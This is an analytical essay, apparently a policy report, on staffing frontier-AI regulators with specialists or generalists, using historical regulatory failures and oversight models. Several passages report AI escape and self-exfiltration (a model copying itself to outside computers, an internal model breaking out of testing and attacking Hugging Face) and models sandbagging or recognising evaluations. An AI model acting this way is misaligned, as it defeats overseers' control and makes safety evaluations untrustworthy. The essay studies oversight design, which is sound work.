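# Technical specialists and generalist officials in the regulation of frontier AI

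## Two ways to staff a regulator

A government that regulates a dangerous technology has to decide what kind of officials will do the work. It can hire specialists, who are trained in the technology and can test or inspect it themselves. Or it can rely on generalists, whom it chooses for administrative, legal or political ability and who depend on others for technical knowledge. Governments now face this choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. The choice matters most for early detection, which means recognising a fault or danger before it causes serious harm.

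In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a company testing an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers outside the company's control. They ask who in government would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers officials would need to stop it. The commentator Anton Leicht recounts a similar incident in *Locked Down*. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model, without instruction, broke out of testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since said that it wants to report misbehaviour by its models to the US federal government and, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, that it would propose a mechanism for doing so. If officials need the company to propose how it will report misbehaviour, they are unlikely to be the first to notice it.

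Officials can learn about a model in two main ways. One is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The other is an incident report, a required or voluntary notice to government that something dangerous has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines incident reporting more narrowly, as documenting and sharing cases where AI has directly or indirectly caused harm. Under that definition, a report comes too late to catch a fault before it causes harm, though it may still help officials catch the next one.

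However officials get their information, they may come to see it as the company does. Capture, a regulator's drift towards the interests or outlook of the firms it regulates, does not require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a less obvious route, in which firms offer regulators expertise mixed with self-interest. Generalists are vulnerable to this because they need someone to explain the technology to them, while specialists are vulnerable to capture because many of them used to work for the firms or hope to.

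Specialists also vary widely in ability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a distinction from the sociologists Collins and Evans between the expertise to converse credibly with people who build a technology and the expertise to build it. The paper argues that AI governance today relies mostly on the conversational kind, which starts to become inadequate as systems grow more opaque. An agency can therefore fill its posts with people who follow the field closely and still have nobody who could rerun a company's test.

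### Detection, judgement and action

Oversight takes three steps. Detection is noticing a sign that something may be wrong, judgement is deciding what the sign means, and action is using authority to respond. The steps require different abilities, and an agency can succeed at one but fail at the next.

The American car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did this with a faulty ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims. The agency had received data on the defect as early as 2003, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector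 General. In June 2007 GM gave the agency a state trooper's report on a fatal crash that named the switch as a possible reason the air bags had not opened. Two staff members reviewed the report, but neither noted the link. Officials later told the auditors that they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy.

Detection worked in the minimal sense that the clue reached the right office. Judgement failed, partly for a technical reason. Investigators assumed that air bags ran on their own reserve of energy, as the first generation had, in which case the position of the ignition switch would not matter. They held that assumption for a decade, according to a congressional report quoted in Consumerist's *Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Detect GM Ignition Switch Issue* (2014). Car defects were their whole job, but their knowledge was out of date, and the agency never carried out its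 training plan. Another cause was that the screener responsible for monitoring the problem left in 2008 and nobody took over the task. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told the agency everything it knew.

A regulator can also fail at the last step, by not acting on what it knows. When lead contaminated the drinking water of Flint, Michigan, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not issue an emergency order until January 2016. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA had authority, sufficient information to issue emergency order* (2016) found that the agency could have issued one by June 2015. The agency's own water expert had already raised concerns. According to Government Executive's *IG Faults EPA for Not Intervening Seven Months Sooner* (2016), the regional office held back because it mistakenly believed it lacked the authority to intervene. A good administrative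 lawyer might have corrected that mistake, but more chemists would not have.

### Four arrangements

Agencies differ in who takes each step as well as in whom they employ. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities.

| Arrangement | Detection | Judgement | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists with legal powers | Agency staff test and inspect, by right | The same staff | The same agency |
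| Specialists who only advise | Agency staff test, usually with the company's consent | Agency staff give an opinion; others decide what weight it carries | Ministers or another agency |
| Generalists with emergency powers | Companies, employees, users or the press raise the alarm | Senior officials, with whatever advice they can gather | The same officials |
| Generalists who borrow expertise | Outside evaluators test or audit | Evaluators report and officials interpret | Officials |

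Giving specialists legal powers removes the handovers. The person who finds a fault understands it and works for the body that can order a remedy, so less information is lost. Regulators of other hazardous industries work like this. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that American nuclear plants have inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. Staff who can run their own tests also don't have to take a company's word, which makes the regulator much more independent. The drawback is that specialists are expensive. *Law Proofing the Future* reports a severe shortage of AI experts in the US federal government, where pay is too low to recruit and keep them.

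Licensing also faces a political objection. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that one licensing body could handle risks as broad as those of frontier AI. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he also argues that licensing concentrates too much power, and he expects both the industry and its opponents to put pressure on whoever holds it. His concern about breadth seems weaker, since an agency could license for a short list of dangers and leave the rest to others. His concern about pressure is harder to answer, because voters cannot easily tell whether an expert body has refused a licence for good reasons.

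Specialists who only advise avoid some of this. Elected politicians still make the decision and answer for it. A government can often set up an advisory office without passing a law, so it can start testing within months, and companies may be franker with testers who cannot fine them. Public testers also lack the commercial conflicts of interest that private ones may have. But other people are free to ignore the specialists. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes one expert office whose findings nobody has a legal duty to heed, and another that also lacks regulatory powers but appears to have real influence across its government. The second office is much better funded, and its senior people have close ties to the rest of government, though influence of that sort can disappear with a change of minister.

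The case for generalists with emergency powers is that specialists prepare for the dangers they know about, and predictions fail. Mengesha and colleagues note that influenza topped Britain's register of risks from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms. A government might do better to keep a general ability to mobilise, coordinate and give orders in any emergency. This costs little between crises. Generalists can act very fast because they already hold the authority, and they are politically answerable for using it. They also have no long daily contact with the firms, which removes one source of capture.

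Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure which government abilities would be useful across many AI emergencies. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. But when they counted only abilities that would stop the chain of events, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32 per cent. They also judged existing institutions better able to improvise against AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks than against a loss of control over the AI itself. This was a small pilot in which the researchers themselves rated 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so it is at best a hint that general readiness helps in nearly every emergency but is rarely sufficient.

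Emergency powers also weaken accountability, even when elected officials are involved, because a minister who can halt a model overnight can also decline to do so without disclosing why. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts official discretion, which rests on relationships and too often on politics, with a process that outsiders can check because it has published thresholds and fixed timelines.

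The remaining option is to borrow expertise from outside evaluators, private or non-profit bodies that test models or audit companies. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) reports that many national authorities under the European Union's AI Act have little or no technical expertise in assessing AI, and pairs them with third-party assessors who know both the legal requirements and the tests. An outside evaluator can pay market salaries and grow faster than a civil service. Ball wants the private sector to do much of the work of verifying safety claims. This costs the public less, particularly if companies pay for their own audits, but in that case the evaluator depends on the company it is examining for both income and access. Accountability also becomes less clear, because the official signs the decision but the evaluator supplies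 the reasons for it.

Borrowing expertise also requires someone in government who can understand the experts' reports. NHTSA had commissioned three independent investigations into Chevrolet Cobalt crashes in which the front air bags had not opened, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014). One commissioned report spelled out the ignition-switch theory, but the agency did not follow it up. The committee's majority staff were writing at the height of a scandal, but the inspector general's audit supports their main point, that NHTSA staff did not understand the systems they were screening.

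Real agencies mix these arrangements, for instance by putting a generalist in charge of specialist staff. John Nay and Troy Paredes, writing in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, want agencies to have AI engineers work alongside their lawyers, so that they combine technical and legal knowledge before issuing a rule. Both work for an AI company, and their main interest is in rules that accommodate AI. The same arrangement would also help with detection, though they don't argue for it on those grounds.

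### What is unusual about frontier AI

Few companies build frontier models, so a government can afford a team of specialists for each one, which it could never do for restaurants. But because there are so few, most of the experts it wants to hire come from the companies it would oversee. The number of companies may grow. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that regulators had implicitly relied on there being a few leading firms to track, and that new methods of improving models could allow many more to enter the field.

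The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws take years. This pace is a problem for generalists, who need time to gather advice, but also for specialists, whose knowledge goes out of date. NHTSA's investigators were one generation of air bags behind. An AI specialist could fall as far behind in about a year, so an agency has to keep acquiring expertise.

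Developers hold most of the evidence. They know what data they used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests, and they disclose only part of this. They also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that unless officials have some view into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any of them knew it existed. Even a brilliant specialist with no right to see the tests would have to rely largely on public information.

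There is also no settled measure of safety. In mature safety-critical industries, engineers can often show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet do that for a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed during evaluation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* draws a contrast with nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges and measure isotope ratios, whereas a model's abilities cannot be measured so concretely.

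This last feature is the hardest to weigh. If experts cannot say how dangerous a model is, their advantage at the judgement step shrinks, and a sensible generalist who asks blunt questions may do nearly as well. But generalists do best when they can compare a number with a fixed limit, and here there is no such number. A specialist can at least tell a weak test from a strong one. Better evaluations would probably help both, and the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* suggests that they could make policy decisions faster and more confident.

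Finally, a model can be dangerous before it is released. Companies use their most capable models internally, often with fewer safeguards and with permission to change code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of the user complaints, outside research or press coverage that a released model does, so regulators depend on what the company chooses or is obliged to tell them. They examined European, Californian and New York rules and a proposed US federal law, and found gaps in how all four handle internal use. Part of the difficulty is that officials need information to know where to look, but must already be looking to get it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) likewise wants safeguards to cover risky uses that are out of public view.

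This may matter more for staffing than anything else on the list. Alarm oversight, where the overseer waits for others to report a problem, depends on someone outside being able to see the problem. Inside a laboratory, only employees and the company itself are in a position to raise an alarm. Patrol oversight, where the overseer looks continuously, does not depend on them in the same way, but it needs a legal right to look and staff who understand what they are looking at.

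### What the evidence can show

No government has run the four arrangements side by side on the same technology, so the evidence is indirect. Historical argument provides the reasons people have given for and against expert officials, and sometimes shows how well those reasons held up, but it cannot show how often experts do better. Formal models can show, for example, when an adviser with interests of their own will pass on bad news, but the conclusions are only as good as the models' stated assumptions. Experiments can isolate judgement well by giving specialists and non-specialists the same case and comparing their answers, but the subjects don't face pressure from a company or have to persuade a minister.

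Statistical studies of agencies draw on large numbers of real decisions, but agencies do not assign staff at random. If the best inspectors go to the worst sites, they will be associated with more accidents. Official inquiries can trace a single warning through an agency, which statistics cannot do, and they are the best source on where the process failed. But governments mostly order them after disasters, when hindsight makes the decisive clue look more obvious than it was. The trooper's report, for example, reached an office that by the time of the audit was receiving roughly 330 consumer complaints a day and setting aside about 90 per cent of them. The record of AI oversight in 2025 and 2026 covers the technology in question, but it is short, and faults that officials catch quietly before release may leave no public record.

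## The historical arguments for and against expert officials

### General ability

The case for generalist officials took its modern form in Britain in 1854, as part of an attack on patronage. Politicians gave government jobs to relatives and supporters, and two senior officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, proposed to fill them by competitive examination instead. They wrote that the service attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable" (quoted in Willis 2019). Some contemporaries thought this unfair. One member of the House of Lords objected that, after more than five years of inquiry, the two men had no excuse for mistakes, let alone misrepresentation (Hansard).

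The Northcote-Trevelyan report of 1854 called for officials with enough ability and independence to advise ministers and, to some extent, influence them. The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay argued that such ability transfers to any post. His committee reported in the same year on recruitment to the Indian Civil Service, which governed British India. He held that people who study subjects unconnected with any profession until they are 21 or 22 will generally do better in every profession than people who began training for it at 18. Their studies served "to open, to invigorate, and to enrich the mind". He thought the choice of subject hardly mattered, and had told Parliament in 1853 that if the universities taught Cherokee instead of Greek, the student who wrote the best Cherokee verses would still generally be the superior man.

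Macaulay's evidence was the later success of men who had won honours at Oxford and Cambridge. But many of those men also had the connections that led to high office, so their careers cannot show how much their studies contributed. The Cherokee example is better read as an argument that a hard examination in any subject selects people who are clever and willing to work. That is plausible, but such people may still need to learn the subject before they can do a technical job, and Macaulay thought they did. His committee wanted successful candidates to study Indian history, law, accounts, banking and a local language before they took up their posts.

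The East India Company had already tried an alternative, teaching its recruits relevant subjects for fifty years at its own college, Haileybury, which closed soon after the reform. Lowell, an American political scientist who studied how colonial officials were recruited, concluded in 1900 that the United States should set up a college "not altogether unlike Haileybury".

The Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968), an official review, points out that Northcote and Trevelyan, unlike Macaulay, had seen advantages in newer and more relevant subjects, such as geography and political economy. As the home and Indian services grew, people forgot this difference, and the tradition of the "all-rounder" emerged in Britain. Competitive examination took another 15 years to become the main way into the civil service, according to the Civil Service blog's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015).

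Macaulay's argument has some force for frontier AI, where knowledge goes out of date so fast that the ability to learn quickly is very valuable. But officials who learn quickly still need time in the post and someone to learn from.

### Knowledge as power

In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that trained officials had displaced amateurs almost everywhere because bureaucracy was technically superior to other ways of organising work. It was faster, more precise and more continuous. He attributed its power to officials' technical training and to the knowledge of facts that they pick up in their duties and keep in their files. A politician in charge of such officials is like a dilettante facing experts, and the officials strengthen their position by keeping what they know secret.

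Weber thought this dangerous. In essays on German government from 1917 and 1918, he argued that parliament should have the right to inspect files, hold inquiries on the spot and, if necessary, cross-examine officials under oath. He thought politicians could control experts without becoming experts themselves, if they had the power to make them explain themselves in front of people who knew the subject.

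He also allowed one exception to the officials' advantage, which is that businesses know more about their own affairs than the bureaucracy does, because factual mistakes can ruin them. Even a regulator with specialist staff is therefore in much the same position with an AI company as a minister is with a department, and needs the same right to inspect files.

James Landis made the case for expert regulators in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He had served on the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. He argued that regulating an industry requires detailed knowledge of how it operates, the ability to change requirements as conditions change, and the power to act energetically in an emergency and enforce the result. He thought legislatures and courts could not meet these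 requirements because they deal with too many other subjects. In his view, expertise came from people who worked on one problem "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year".

Landis's second argument bears more directly on early detection. A court waits for someone to bring a case and then decides on the evidence the two sides produce. This works if both sides can get at the facts, but an individual facing a large company usually can't. An agency can start its own investigation. Landis was in effect defending patrol oversight, and his reason for it applies to AI systems that only their developers can see.

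In 1960 he reviewed the regulatory agencies for President-elect Kennedy and found long delays and a decline in the quality of the people running them. He also thought that daily contact with industry representatives drew honest and capable regulators towards the industry's point of view. The continuity he had praised in 1938 also exposed officials to this pressure. He still wanted expert agencies, and hoped that better appointments would repair them.

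### What experts miss

Harold Laski, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, accepted that governments should consult experts at every stage of making policy, but in *The Limitations of the Expert* (1931) he objected to treating their judgement as final. He argued that intense study of one subject makes people lose some of their common sense and find it hard to accept new views. He also thought experts judge everything else by how it relates to their own results, and tend to ignore evidence from outside their profession. His most important charge was that experts move from facts to recommendations without noticing that they have added their own values, which deserve no special authority.

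The General Motors case fits part of Laski's description of experts, since a state trooper from outside the profession noticed the link that the car-defect investigators missed. But a better-informed specialist would have seen it too. Laski gave examples of experts going wrong but did not count how often laymen do, so his essay identifies a real weakness in experts without showing that generalists make fewer mistakes.

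His point about values is stronger. Suppose specialists estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Whether to allow its release depends on what the public would gain and who would suffer if things went wrong, and a virologist has no special authority on those questions.

### Experts advise, generalists decide

The usual compromise is therefore for experts to supply the facts and probabilities, and for a generalist who answers to the public to make the decision. An old saying is that experts should be on tap but not on top. This arrangement preserves Laski's distinction between facts and values, and it gives voters someone to remove. But it depends on the generalist being able to tell good advice from bad.

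C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961) describes a case in which ministers followed the wrong scientific adviser. In 1942 Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser and friend, gave ministers an estimate of how many German houses British bombers could destroy. Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, calculated that the estimate was five times too high, and Patrick Blackett, working independently, put the error at six times. Ministers accepted Lindemann's estimate, which according to Snow the postwar survey showed to be ten times too high. Snow admired Tizard, which may have affected his account. The air force also already had orders to bomb cities, so the estimate probably supported the policy more than it caused it. Even so, the government had received correct criticism from two good scientists and chose the adviser whom the prime minister trusted.

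In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a layperson can do in that position. He listed five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues and answers objections, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of the expert's credentials, what interests might bias the expert, and how the expert's past judgements turned out. A layperson can use all five without redoing the calculation. A minister using the list in 1942 would at least have noticed that two people had separately reached similar corrections.

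For frontier AI, several items on the list are weak. Agreement among experts means little if they all rely on the same company's test results. Many of the people best placed to judge credentials work for the companies or used to. Track records take time to build, and if a warning leads a company to fix a fault, there will be no disaster to prove the warning right. A generalist can spot conflicts of interest more easily, but an adviser with a conflict can still be correct.

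A generalist can therefore weigh some advice that they cannot check, provided that at least two independent advisers disagree openly. If all the experts share a mistake, questioning them will probably not reveal it. The compromise also helps little at the first step of oversight, because a generalist can weigh only the warnings they receive. Someone lower down has to recognise that a test result is odd and decide to pass it on.

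### The attack on the amateur

By the 1960s, critics thought Britain was managing the compromise badly. *The Administrators*, a pamphlet from the left-wing Fabian Society, argued that a civil service can be judged only by how well it suits its time. The Fulton Committee, which sat from 1966 to 1968, agreed and concluded that the service still rested on "the philosophy of the amateur", in which the ideal administrator was a gifted layman who could take a practical view of a problem on any subject. Key officials rarely stayed in a job for more than two or three years.

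Specialists worked in separate hierarchies, while generalists kept control of policy and money. The whole service employed only 309 accountants and excluded them from responsibility for financial control. In the chapter *The Tasks of the Modern Civil Service*, the committee complained that administrators often had to advise on subjects they did not sufficiently understand, or take decisions whose significance they did not fully grasp, though it did not claim that they lacked ability. It added that this hindered useful contact with experts inside and outside government. That last complaint is serious for the compromise, since a generalist who knows too little about a field may not know whom to consult or what to ask.

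The committee wanted specialists to get management training and a route to the top, but not to replace administrators, who it thought should specialise early in either economic and financial work or social policy. It also saw a drawback in moving experts into general administration, because an economist absorbed in daily business would stop being a first-rate economist.

Lord Simey, a professor who sat on the committee, wrote the best reply. He thought that Macaulay had been right and that the service needed the best brains that schools and universities could supply. He argued that Treasury administrators had acquired much expert knowledge on the job, which the committee undervalued because it came without a degree or professional qualification. They also had to explain things to ministers and members of Parliament, who were not experts. Simey repeated a criticism that government had taken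 on economists faster than it could use them; their number had risen from 19 in 1963 to 106 in 1967. He thought both kinds of official were necessary, and that the problem was to settle their relationships and responsibilities.

Simey was right that people can become experts after they join, but they are unlikely to if they change jobs every two or three years. His reply therefore answers Fulton's complaint about amateurs better than it answers the complaint about rotation. Neither side had compared the decisions of generalists with those of specialists. The committee's evidence described how departments worked and how civil servants felt about it, so it only weakly supports the claim that the generalist was "obsolete at all levels".

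Harold Wilson's government accepted the main structural proposals. It set up a Civil Service Department in 1968 and a Civil Service College in 1970, and in 1971 the service merged its administrative, executive and clerical classes. But the government refused to give preference to graduates with relevant degrees, and it never divided administrators into the two specialist groups. A single grading structure covered only the most senior posts for the next decade. Margaret Thatcher abolished the Civil Service Department in 1981.

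Norman Hunt, who had helped to draft the report, later blamed senior civil servants for this outcome in *The Civil Servants* (1980), written with the journalist Peter Kellner. Hunt was not a neutral judge, since the proposals were partly his own. Another of the committee's ideas, moving some government work into separate bodies, returned in a different form in a 1988 report known as Next Steps. *The Official History of the British Civil Service* (2011) describes Fulton and Next Steps as the two reports that dominated reform in the period. Rapid rotation continued after both, and Tom Sasse and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a research body, documented its costs in *Moving On* (2019).

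### The American dispute in the courts

In the United States the same argument has become a constitutional one. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has changed both the power of expert agencies to interpret the law and the independence of their leaders.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Herring-fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers aboard their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities". He argued that judges do have that competence, and that the parties can explain the technical background to them. An agency's opinion may still persuade a court, particularly when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, and Congress may still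 expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

Justice Elena Kagan replied that many ambiguities in statutes are really scientific questions, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs. At the oral argument she had used AI as an example, saying that Congress can hardly see a week ahead on it, so any statute will leave gaps. She doubted that judges should fill them. The day before the ruling, the Court had illustrated her concern in an air-pollution opinion that repeatedly confused nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, with nitrous oxide, an anaesthetic. The error did not affect the reasoning, and the Court corrected it.

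*Loper Bright* leaves an agency free to employ specialists and make findings of fact, but the agency can no longer rely on their expertise to stretch an unclear statute. The case arose from a rule that required fishing companies to pay for observers on their boats. An AI regulator might well want to put evaluators inside laboratories on similar terms, and it would be wise to have Congress grant that power explicitly.

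The second change was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for the president. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had described the FTC as a "body of experts" and upheld that limit on removal. Courts had at first applied the precedent broadly to agencies run by boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

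Writing for the majority, Roberts did not dispute that commissioners may know more than presidents. He argued that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president, so that voters know whom to blame. He wrote that protecting commissioners from the president does not produce "a promised land of technocratic governance", because it often just makes them more subservient to Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, accepted that Congress could enlist experts as advisers as long as it makes the laws itself. But he warned that accountability through elections cannot be the only safeguard, and that the president now controls very wide powers that Congress had given to independent bodies.

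In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed nuclear energy, the money supply and chemical hazards among the subjects that Congress and past presidents had wanted to keep at some distance from party politics. She argued that some decisions should depend on judgement and expertise as well as on who is in office. She relied on the reasoning of 1935 that an official whom someone else can remove at will cannot be expected to stay independent of that person's wishes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports her warning that the ruling would upset the structure of bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also quotes Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, who thought the ruling's language could give the president direct control over almost all federal employees.

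On early detection, the dissent worries that an official may hesitate to report a danger in a product the White House favours, while the majority worries that a protected official may fail to act on a warning and nobody can remove him. The failures over the ignition switch and Flint's water both happened at agencies whose heads the president could dismiss at will, so that power evidently does not guarantee a prompt response. Two cases can't show that independent commissions respond faster. Statistical comparisons of career officials with political appointees offer a better test.

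Technical difficulty will not by itself win an agency an exemption. The Court left open a possible exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but based it on the bank's historical tradition. In a separate, narrow ruling the same day, it sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, because the administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Specialists below the top level may also be losing protection. Gorsuch noted that the government had moved tens of thousands more posts into a category without the usual civil service safeguards against dismissal.

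The majority left some room for independent experts. It observed that not every office Congress creates holds executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. Congress could perhaps still protect the leaders of a body that tested AI models and reported its findings, but the president could almost certainly dismiss those leaders if the body could also fine a company or halt a release.

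## Formal models of expertise, alarms and dependence on industry

### Patrols and alarms

Landis wanted agencies to start their own investigations because people harmed by a large company can rarely get at the facts. The best-known argument for waiting for complaints instead is in McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Critics thought the US Congress hardly oversaw federal agencies at all. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics had missed a method that took less effort than searching for problems. They called this method "fire alarm" oversight and the active search "police patrol" oversight.

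Members of Congress can oversee agencies by patrol, which means reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. They can also set up alarms by giving citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* explains why politicians who want re-election would prefer alarms. Complaints lead them to the decisions that voters care about, they get credit for fixing the problems, and interest groups pay for most of the monitoring. Politicians on patrol spend much of their time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong. Alarms may also deter misconduct, as Cameron and Gordon (2021) note in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, because an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave well.

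Oversight that relies on alarms works only if someone sees the harm, wants to report it, and can persuade the overseer that it is real. These conditions are often easy to meet when Congress oversees agencies. An agency acts mostly through published rules and decisions about particular people, so a farmer who loses a subsidy knows it at once. Congress can also reverse a bad rule the following year. Politicians lose no votes over a harm that no voter notices, so ignoring it is efficient for them even if it is bad for the country.

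A regulator that oversees companies cannot save time by ignoring dangers that nobody reports, because it must prevent harm whether or not anyone complains. Companies don't have to explain most of their decisions publicly or inform the people they put at risk. Some harms are also permanent. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and posts them online, no order can undo the release.

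The first condition, that someone sees the harm, is the weakest for frontier AI. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), most regulations and standards make the companies that develop or deploy a system mainly responsible for monitoring it. These companies look for failures in their own operating data. Public incident databases rely mainly on press reports and public disclosures. They can reveal cases that a company missed, but they cannot replace its monitoring.

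Those who do see a problem may not want to report it. Cameron and Gordon describe a model by the economist Prendergast in which clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when he wrongly grants one. Users of AI probably behave the same way. They may well complain when a model refuses a harmless request, but those who get dangerous help from it have every reason to keep quiet. A regulator that relies on users' complaints will therefore hear too much about overcautious models and too little about unsafe ones.

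Employees are better placed to raise alarms. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend paying whistleblowers, protecting them, letting them report anonymously, advising them before they decide whether to report, and giving the office that receives the reports enough staff and money. Thirty cases are too few to show how much each measure helps, and people who noticed a problem but did not report it are hard to include in such a study.

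Journalists can raise alarms too. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), developers choose whether to pay the extra cost of making a safe product, the media monitor that choice, and users can pay for reliable reporting before they decide whom to trust. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds regulators and lets commentators investigate either them or the developers. Both models assume that an outsider can pay to find out whether a developer is safe. That assumption is reasonable for a broken promise or a leaked document, but much less so for a fault that shows up only in internal tests.

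The last difficulty is persuading the overseer. Cameron and Gordon report a study of judges who dissent to alert a higher court. A judge whose views are too extreme dissents over small deviations that the higher court would rather let pass, so it learns to ignore him. Some of the people who watch AI companies most closely think the technology may kill everyone, and officials may discount even their correct alarms for the same reason. Cameron and Gordon themselves study election challengers who accuse an incumbent, and they conclude that these accusations can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort.

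### Learning from someone who may be lying

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models when an overseer without expertise can learn from someone who has it. An agency has proposed a new policy, and a legislature must accept or reject it without knowing what the policy would do. An informant who does know says that the proposal is better or worse for the legislature than the existing policy, but may be lying. With some probability a third party reveals the truth, and the legislature can also spend resources to investigate for itself.

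Four conditions help the legislature learn from an informant. The informant may face a penalty for lying, or may want roughly what the legislature wants. Someone may have taken an action that required money or effort, which shows how much the change is worth to them. A third party may also be able to check the informant's claim. Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from the informant. If it also lacks the resources to investigate, it gives up control of a decision by handing it to experts.

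A legislature can learn even from a lie. In an example from Lupia and McCubbins's *Who Controls?* (1994), an informant pays a $10 penalty for lying. The informant receives $11 if the legislature rejects the proposal, $19 if it accepts proposal X, and $24 if it accepts proposal Y. Suppose both X and Y are bad for the legislature. Lying to get X accepted would gain the informant $8, which is less than the penalty, while lying to get Y accepted would gain $13. So if the informant praises the proposal, the legislature can infer that it is Y.

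The deterrent against lying is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a company would gain $5 million by overstating how well a model did in a safety test, and the fine is $20 million. If the regulator's staff would spot the false claim half the time, the expected fine is $10 million, so the company does better by reporting honestly. If they would spot it one time in ten, the expected fine is only $2 million, which is less than the company would gain by lying. Specialists can therefore make a company's reports more truthful by raising the chance of detection, even if they never discover a danger.

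Lupia and McCubbins suggest that a legislature can also create a checker by encouraging informants with opposed interests to compete, since each then risks being exposed by the other. Rival AI companies have a motive to expose each other's false claims, but they usually cannot see each other's internal tests. Government specialists or outside evaluators with access to those tests would be better checkers.

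The condition about costly action creates a trade-off for whistleblowing. An employee who risks a career to report a danger is credible partly because of that risk. Protecting and paying whistleblowers reduces the risk, so more people will come forward, but each report will be weaker evidence. This trade-off is probably good for early detection, provided that the office can tell strong reports from weak ones.

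The basic model assumes that a legislature that investigates learns the truth, which fits AI badly. Lupia and McCubbins note that the model can easily be extended to investigations that sometimes find nothing. But an evaluation of an AI model can also produce a falsely reassuring result, for example because the AI recognises the test and behaves differently. The regulator would then be worse off than if it had found nothing, because it would stop looking.

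### Sorting a thousand reports

Regulators have to read the reports they receive, even if the reports are honest. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports in a year, 10 of which describe something serious, and has two people who could do the first reading. These figures are invented, but regulators commonly have to find a few serious reports among many harmless ones.

The first reader catches 5 of the 10 serious reports and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. The second catches 9 and wrongly flags about 20. The first reader judges almost 90 per cent of the reports correctly, but a reader who dismissed all 1,000 would be right 99 per cent of the time.

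The first reader sends investigators 104 reports, fewer than one in 20 of them serious. The second sends about 29, almost a third of them serious. If each report takes a day to investigate, the agency needs about 21 days to find each serious case with the first reader and about three days with the second. If the agency has only 30 days for this work and picks reports at random, it will find one or two serious cases with the first reader and all nine with the second.

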